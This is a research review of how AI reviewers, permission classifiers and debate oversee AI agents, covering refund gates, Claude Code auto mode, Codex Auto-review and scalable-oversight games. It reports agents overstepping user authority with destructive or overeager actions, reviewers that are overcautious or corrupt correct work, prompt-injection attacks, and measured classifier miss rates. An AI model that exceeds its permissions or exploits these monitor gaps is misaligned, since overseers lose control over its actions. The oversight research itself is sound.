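Qwen was now too cautious, keeping 19 of the 48 violating proposals and improving none of the compliant ones. Mistral repaired 47 of the 48 violations and raised 30 of the 48 compliant proposals to the best option, but it turned another 5 into violations. The same instructions had opposite effects on the two models, so an overseer has to test them on the specific reviewer. Limiting the reviewer's authority is safer, since the gate would have blocked all of Mistral's changes to proposals that were already correct.

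Neither model escalated any cases in 288 reviews. If the overseer wants doubtful cases to reach a person, software should probably send them. Ali suggests, without testing it, that a reviewer could fix provable violations alone while other proposed improvements go to a human or a further vote. Mistral tried to change 94 of the 96 proposals that satisfied the constraint, so with a reviewer like it, almost all of those would be referred. The shop might instead refer only a random sample.

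Ali's tasks offered seven options in a table and had known right answers, and the results may not carry over to larger models or open-ended work. The software behind the gate also had all the figures it needed to find the violations itself. A shop whose software has those figures can run the check on every decision without an AI reviewer. A gate is more useful when a violation is hard to find but easy to verify once someone points it out. For example, a sentence on page 90 of a supplier's contract might rule out a refund.

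### Which duties a record can settle

Ali recommends evidence gates for duties that software can check from a compact record, such as budget limits, minimum coverage and the limits of an agent's authority. Broad review makes more sense when the goal is discretionary, the agent rarely finds the best answer, and the reviewer has proved good at improving permissible answers.

One rule can contain both kinds of duty. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Software can check the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment. A drafter should therefore split each rule into separate conditions before deciding what the reviewer may do about each one. The shop's list might look like this.

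| Condition | Evidence | What the reviewer may do |
|---|---|---|
| The item is not a gift card | Product code in the sales system | Reverse the refund |
| The refund is no larger than the price paid | Sales and payment records | Reduce the refund |
| The agent opened the hospital letter before deciding | Access log that the agent cannot edit | Send the case back for a new decision |
| The circumstances make a late refund fair | The letter and the customer's account | Comment, or refer the case to a supervisor |
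| The reply has a friendly tone | The email | Comment only |

The shop might want an AI model to do this sorting. Rhodes collected 832 conditions from sources including the EU AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA and the rules of a credit agent already in use. Four models from three companies then labelled each condition as either checkable by a fixed procedure or needing judgment.

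On clear cases, the models agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99. Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. On the regulatory text, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. Of 231 conditions, GPT-4o classified 41 as checkable and Llama 3.1 classified 145.

On the credit agent's rules, the models tended to make the same mistake, labelling 29% to 71% of the conditions that need judgment as checkable. This is the more dangerous error, because software will then approve decisions that nobody has judged. The exact percentages are uncertain, since only 24 of the agent's conditions needed judgment.

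Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. When all four models called a condition checkable, they were right 97% of the time on regulatory text but only 83% of the time on the credit agent's rules. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often on the regulatory text, but not reliably on the right answer. Of the 71 conditions that went from disputed to unanimous, the models labelled 58% correctly, whereas calling them all checkable would have been right for 75%.

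Rhodes mainly used an AI model's labels as the right answers for the regulatory text, though the models disagreed about as much on 53 rules that a person had sorted. The paper is mostly about firms that face too many outside rules to sort by hand. A shop with a two-page refund policy can have a person sort the conditions once, before the agent starts work.

The person should also make sure that each check reads only records the agent can't write. Rhodes describes a rule that forbids an agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer explicitly gave it. The system has a consent field, but the agent fills it in, so checking that field would only confirm the agent's own account. A check can also cover too little. In one case, a rule contained three obligations, but the automatically written check tested only one.

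### How to word a ground for reversal

An instruction to "reverse the decision if it is wrong" gives an AI reviewer too much discretion. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five AI models a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 programming tasks and asked whether each program met its written requirement. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 59% when it also had to explain its answer. Explaining also stopped it from accepting faulty programs, but it had accepted only 2% of them before. Asking for an explanation had much less effect on some of the other models.

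In 48% of these false rejections, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would expose it. In 14%, it relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. Jin and Chen suggest making the reviewer cite the exact clause that the program breaks and give an input for which the program produces the wrong output.

They also tested using the reviewer's proposed fix as evidence. Software runs the original program and the fixed one on the same tests. If the original passes and the fix either changes nothing or fails, the software cancels the rejection. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands. On average, this cut false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on the same set of tasks, but most models accepted slightly more faulty programs. Part of the improvement was guaranteed because the tests included the benchmark's own, which the correct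 programs were bound to pass, so an office without such reliable tests should expect a smaller improvement.

Putting these findings together, the shop could word its main ground like this:

> The reviewer may reverse a refund decision only if it quotes the clause the decision breaks, cites an entry in the sales, courier or access records that proves the breach, and names a replacement decision that breaks no clause. It may not reverse a decision just because it prefers another permitted amount.

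Quoting the clause makes it harder for the reviewer to invent a requirement, and software can confirm that the quotation is genuine. Citing the record entry rules out vague claims of error. Naming a compliant replacement prevents the reviewer from correcting one violation with another. If the agent skipped a required step, such as opening the hospital letter, the right refund may still be unknown, so the reviewer should send the case back without naming an amount.

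Nobody has tested this wording, and any list of grounds can leave something out. Ali warns that a gate with an incomplete rule will protect the wrong objective very reliably. For example, if the agent refuses refunds to customers with foreign names and no clause forbids it, the gate will block the reviewer from correcting those refusals. The shop should keep the recommendations that failed the test and have a person read a sample of them, partly to find grounds the list should include.

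### Why an AI reviewer may share the agent's errors

An evidence gate prevents many harmful changes, but it can't help when the reviewer and the agent both miss a violation. When AI models fail on the same question, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

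A reviewer that shares the agent's mistakes will overrate the agent, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's written answers correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, getting 51% right while the smaller Qwen model got 41%. Across all the judges in the study, models received higher scores when their mistakes resembled the judge's own, even after allowing for accuracy.

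Adding more reviewers helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth can be estimated as:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

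All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. Judgment calls can also have more than one defensible answer, and an overseer shouldn't treat a unanimous AI panel as proof that its answer is right.

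A different model can still find errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that an AI model had written. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 64 errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4, from another developer, found 85. Some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. A cheaper model from another developer was no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The size of the gain is uncertain because the original model's results varied a lot between runs, from 29 to 56 errors found in a single round of reviews.

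If the reviewer is a copy of the agent, it should at least start in a new conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the same actions either in the conversation that produced them or in a fresh one. The models tended to be more lenient in the original conversation. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the project's files. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference. Song found only a small and uncertain benefit from a fresh conversation when the task was to find planted errors, but starting one takes almost no effort.

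### When the agent is more capable than the reviewer

A reviewer may also miss problems because the agent is better at hiding them than the reviewer is at finding them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied this with four games between an overseer and an opponent. In Mafia, players try to identify a hidden killer among them. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects programs for hidden faults. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company. In Debate, a judge hears two AI systems argue for opposite answers.

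The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 10 games in 11. For each game, they estimated how skill in each role rises with a model's general ability. They used this to calculate the overseer's chance of success against an opponent with 400 points more general ability. The overseer could work in steps, using a trusted model to check a slightly stronger one, which would then check the next, but every step had to succeed.

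| Game | Chance of successful oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These figures assume the best number of steps, and they fall further as the gap widens. A judge in Debate would be right half the time by guessing, so 51.7% is also a poor result. The figures are projections from lines fitted to results from models role-playing in simplified games. In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents wrote working faults more often, but those faults were no harder to spot.

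The games involve an opponent that is trying to win, so they don't show how well a weak reviewer catches an honest agent's mistakes. But they are a reason to prefer grounds for overruling that don't depend on the reviewer's skill. Software can compare a delivery date with a refund date equally well however capable the agent is, as long as the agent can't alter either date. The gate doesn't protect against a capable agent that misuses its discretion without breaking a listed rule. To guard against such misuse, the overseer needs evidence about the agent's aims.

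### Who is responsible for the whole result

Splitting work among several agents and reviewers can leave nobody responsible for the whole. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it can affect teams of AI agents too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose a balance.

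With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behavior from one task or from tests of a single agent.

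Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap. The researchers tried assigned reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other's work, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped some teams but not others.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. It also worked on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which still had a gap of 8 points. A similar arrangement, with an independent ethics lead, improved the ethical scores of consulting proposals written by teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents.

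To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice harm to patients, and to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but explained the news results less clearly. The specification seems to have helped by making the agents' choices more cautious, and didn't by itself lead to more testing.

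Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the target. A team that catches fewer sepsis cases also spends less, so an overseer with different priorities might not count the whole gap between the team and the single agent as error. The study also tested only Claude models.

Ali's case for narrow authority is compatible with a safety lead who can change any file, because Ali limited the reasons for which a reviewer could make a change, while Srinivasan and colleagues widened the part of the work that one agent could change. The shop could combine the two by making one reviewer responsible for the whole case, including the decision, the payment and the email to the customer, and letting it reverse only on the listed grounds. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't report how often the safety leads spoiled work that was already right, so a shop that appoints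 one should measure its corruption rate.

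## Approving a coding agent's actions

AI reviewers that can refuse actions only on limited grounds are already widely used to oversee coding agents. An agent asked to fix a bug may propose hundreds of actions in one session, such as running tests, installing a package or deleting a folder. Most are harmless, but a few could erase data, publish a password or break a system that customers use. Reviewing the finished code would be too late to prevent this, so a reviewer has to allow or block each action before it runs.

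### Why asking every time becomes deference

The simplest method is to ask the user. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, waited for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. The user can decide each request afresh and refuse for any reason, but users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure was 93% in March, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026).

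Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But people who see hundreds of harmless prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%).

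Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the checks off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled, and that about half of active command-line users had written rules letting some commands run without a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 they had approved a prompt that didn't make the action's effects clear.

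### The permission-prompt study

Anthropic tested how well people catch a dangerous command when they do get a permission prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

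The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, or 13.6%, even though they appeared to be deciding each one afresh. Claude Code's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to review every command would therefore have gained almost nothing. The testers also did worse on the commands that auto mode missed, catching about 5% of them, compared with 15% of those it caught.

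People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

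The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad approval, so developers at work might do better. The published results also include how often the testers and auto mode caught dangerous actions, but not how often either blocked safe commands during the study.

People do much better in short sessions with clear prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

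The prompts in Yan's experiment described each action in plain language, and so many actions were out of bounds that participants had good reason to stay alert. For another group, a model approved the routine actions, which cut the prompts from 18 to 10, but that group blocked no more of the seven out-of-bounds actions (53.9%). Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so cutting hundreds of prompts might still help. But the result suggests that people won't necessarily judge better just because they see fewer prompts.

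### Why users question plans more than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of command prompts. This may mean that people's judgment is more useful for reviewing what the agent is trying to do than for reviewing each step. The survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues fits this view. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky command.

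Another possible explanation is that plans deserve rejection more often, since there are many ways to approach a task but few reasons to refuse a routine test run. People who ask for a plan may also be more careful than average. A user may also reject a plan just to have the agent revise it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

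The amount of information users see also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things a user can review, whereas most approval prompts show a raw command on one line. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected file changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands. If the amount of information explains the contrast, more informative command prompts would help as much as asking users to approve plans.

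Anthropic's figures can't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't show whether the rejected plans were worse than the approved ones, so the 39% could include many good plans that were changed for the worse. Reviewing plans still looks like a sensible use of a person's time, because there are few plans and they contain the judgment calls. It can't replace checking commands, because an agent chooses many of its commands only after the user has approved the plan.

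### How auto mode and Auto-review decide

Auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review both use an AI model to answer approval prompts that a person would otherwise answer. Auto mode is now the default for terminal sessions and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and make ordinary edits inside the project without review, since the user can inspect and undo those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one. The classifier's fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about it before deciding.

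The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this stops the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. Adding the explanations and results also made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. Showing it only the actions reduced misses further, but it then blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

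More than twenty default rules define what the classifier should block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and skipping safeguards on shared systems. The classifier also has to determine whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

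OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read and edit files and run commands freely. To do something outside the sandbox, such as contact a website, it must ask for approval. Auto-review sends that request to a separate Codex agent. Unlike auto mode's classifier, this reviewer can read the agent's visible messages and the results of its tools, and can look up missing facts, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It checks for leaks of private data, attempts to find passwords, lasting damage to security, and destructive actions that are hard to reverse. It may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

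Both reviewers check whether an action is harmful, irreversible or outside what the user wanted, not whether it is the best action available. If the refund shop has a coding agent add a monthly report to its database, either reviewer should block a command that deletes the customer records but would allow a clumsy design that makes the report slow. The grounds for refusal are narrow, as with an evidence gate, but here a model judges whether they apply, and no software has to confirm a violation.

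Someone still has to check the quality of the work, usually by reviewing the code. OpenAI uses another AI reviewer for this. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe its aim as finding comments with the highest value of:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an AI reviewer's comment is 60% likely to be right, takes $10 of a programmer's time to check and does $20 of harm if wrong (all invented figures). The comment is worth $42 on average if it would prevent a $100 bug, but loses $15 if it would only fix a $5 typo. OpenAI therefore accepts that the reviewer will miss some problems in return for fewer false alarms, partly because programmers stop using a tool that interrupts them too often. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could also trust the reviewer too much and take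 a clean review as a guarantee.

### What happens to 10,000 actions

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates auto-review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review approves 713 and denies 7. After four of the denials, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user.

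The user therefore gets three questions instead of 720. OpenAI calls the figures illustrative and says the proportions depend on the work and the sandbox setup. The figures don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, or whether all seven denials were right.

In this example, the sandbox handles 93% of the actions without review. Auto-review never examines what happens inside the sandbox's limits, so where those limits are set matters as much as the reviewer's skill. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox first, with narrow exceptions for safe work.

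### How often the reviewers make mistakes

The two companies measured false blocks on real work, but most of their tests of missed dangers used synthetic cases. In an "overeager" action, the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. Prompt injection means planting instructions in a file or web page to redirect the agent.

| Reviewer | Test | Safe actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
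|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 0.4% | |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | | 5.7% |
| Auto-review | Real requests that OpenAI users had approved | 0.9% | |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | | 0.7% |

The 17% miss rate is probably the most useful figure for auto mode, because those actions came from real sessions. But it is based on only about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

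The 0.9% for Auto-review counts requests that users had approved and the reviewer denied. Since users approve nearly everything, some of those denials may have been correct.

Auto mode's two stages show the trade-off between the two kinds of error. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of safe ones. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

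Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much damage they do. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, again an invented figure. Out of 10,000 actions, auto mode would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 40 safe ones. If both mistakes were equally harmful, the check would do more harm than good. It becomes worthwhile once a dangerous action does about five times as much harm as a false block. A false block usually means the agent has to make one more attempt, while a dangerous action can cause a company to lose its data.

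### After a refusal

When either reviewer denies an action, the session normally continues. The reviewer sends back a reason, and the agent has to find a safer way or ask the user. At OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials.

Claude Code and Codex both involve a person after repeated refusals. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running unattended, it stops instead. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can also approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

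These limits, like confidence routing, send a person the cases that most need attention, but they don't ensure that the person will decide well. After the agent has tried several things it shouldn't have, a user who returns to manual approval gets the same kind of prompt that testers usually approved in Anthropic's study. The prompt could at least show what the reviewer objected to. Users might rely too much on the reviewer's verdict, as people did in fact-checking, but an unnecessary refusal here usually does little harm.

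Anthropic and OpenAI both advise against relying on these systems alone. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is compatible with the 13.6% result only if people see few such requests and have time to read them. An organisation can arrange that by letting the classifier handle routine commands and writing rules that always send certain actions to a person. Claude Code applies these rules in every mode. OpenAI says Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't meant to protect against a model that hides its aims.

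### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic and OpenAI each tested their own product, and each has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic reported serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their work could explain the gap.

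Anthropic also paid outside firms to test auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using Auto-review. Even with permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode can account for little of the Claude result. The developer Simon Willison wrote that he would like more independent confirmation.

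Independent tests have been less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance requests, such as cancelling old jobs when it wasn't clear which ones the user meant. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions overall. Its classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and blocked 32% of the safe ones. With auto mode, Claude Code completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, only slightly more than the 29.7% it completed safely with no permission checks.

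Ji and colleagues say these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The test also predates improvements Anthropic made over the summer, but it is still relevant to judgment calls. When a request is this ambiguous, the agent should probably ask what the user meant before acting, and 57% of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues wanted it to ask.

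In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 682 tasks where a careless approach would do damage. The agent caused harm in 14.8% of them, compared with 19.7% when it ran without approval. The study used a different model as the classifier and a non-Claude model as the agent, so it is weak evidence about the product Anthropic ships.

Their more useful finding is that the same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, depending on the files it uses, and a reviewer can't tell which from the command's text alone. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. A reviewing model then gets a short report of what changed, and the system keeps or discards the result.

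The test used 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless version that had the same request and command. Without the report, the reviewing model blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless versions, and harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous ones. With the better evidence in the report, those figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%.

The method added about half a second for each command it allowed. It works only for effects that stay inside the copy. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or a payment, the reviewer still has to decide from a description of what will happen. Wu, Chen and colleagues were also testing their own design, partly on tasks they had created.

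## Judging a debate between AI systems

A reviewer can't always test an action in a safe copy of the environment first, and some decisions rest on more material than any reviewer could read. Making the decision independently is impractical in these cases, but deferring to the agent is risky if nobody knows how reliable it is. One possible solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system. The judge rules on the points the two sides dispute, without deferring to either side or redoing the task.

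### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. The simplest version has five steps:

1. Two AI systems, the debaters, see a question.
2. Each debater states its answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements until they reach a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for example the debater who said the most useful true thing.
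5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each learns to maximise its chance of winning.

Training an AI system through debate should teach it to give answers that survive criticism. After training, it can answer questions without holding a debate. Most experiments, however, have used debate to check individual answers rather than to train systems.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may know little about either place, but now only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough. Each debater pursues only the line of argument it expects to win with, instead of listing every fact about beaches and weather. A debater that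 switches its answer to Hawaii loses.

A debate about the $200 coffee machine could narrow in the same way. One system defends the half refund, because a three-week hospital stay still left the customer nine of the 30 days to return the machine. The other replies that she went into hospital two weeks after delivery and came out on day 35. The judge can settle that point from the dates on the hospital's letter.

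The overseer sets the standard of review by choosing the question for the debaters. The judge decides the matter afresh, with their help, if they argue about which refund is best, but does reasonableness review if they argue about whether a competent clerk could have paid half. The main experiments used questions with one right answer, so they don't show how well debate works when several refunds are acceptable.

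### Why honesty should win

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. If that is true, a debater does best by being honest, because a false statement gives the opponent an easy way to win. The researchers say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a particular kind of task.

The theoretical argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge working alone can answer only questions it can solve quickly. If an AI system supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are quick to check, a class called NP. If two perfect debaters argue, the judge can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, a class that includes finding the best move in many board games and that most researchers believe is much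 larger than NP.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits that half again, and so on. After about 30 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime, not count all the primes.

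Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which two programs debated which digit an image showed, each revealing a few of its pixels to a simple judge. The judge saw only six pixels in total, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Arguments too long to check

Bob wins the prime-number debate only if he knows which half is wrong. But a dishonest debater could build a long argument with an error that neither side can find. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but can't point to the faulty step, so the judge sees no reason to reject the argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

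A related weakness of the original theory is that the honest debater might need an impossibly long computation to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols in which the honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses far more.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a reply to the obfuscated-arguments problem in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that smaller claim.

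The estimator can cast doubt on a flawed argument without finding the error. Suppose the prover's argument has 100 steps and the estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being right, which is too low to establish its conclusion. A prover that doesn't know where the error is can't gain by challenging any particular estimate.

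The guarantee holds only if true claims have stable supporting arguments, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A 100-step argument that fails when each step is slightly doubtful wouldn't qualify, even if its conclusion is true.

### Early experiments with a hidden text

Early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI systems argued over a question about the plot of a science-fiction story that they could read but the judge couldn't. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, and human judges did better than AI judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had also found an advantage for debate when the judge couldn't see the source text.

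Results were weaker when the debaters had no private information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton, debate under this condition didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the earlier gains probably came from quotations that gave judges evidence they lacked, much as selected quotations helped human fact-checkers.

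Consultancy was also easy to outperform in some experiments, because the consultant had to defend an assigned answer even when it was wrong. An agent defending its own decision would usually believe what it was arguing.

### Human judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate on ten scientific and technical topics unfamiliar to most people, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of whom had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed.

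Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy made no significant difference, with accuracy at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The study had 507 human judges but split them across five conditions, so each result comes from roughly a hundred people. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group and finished only nine points above it. Its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

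Judges were more often right when they were more confident after the debate. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with at least 75% confidence. An overseer could therefore route the judges' verdicts by confidence.

Combining several people's verdicts gave the best results. Carro and colleagues put judges into groups and weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, which roughly approximates the log-odds weights in the best voting rule. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. With equally weighted votes, it reached 62.5%. Discussing the case for three to ten minutes didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. An overseer with several human judges should probably collect their votes separately.

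### AI judges

Debate helped some AI judges and harmed others. The table shows how accurate they were before and after reading the same kind of debate.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
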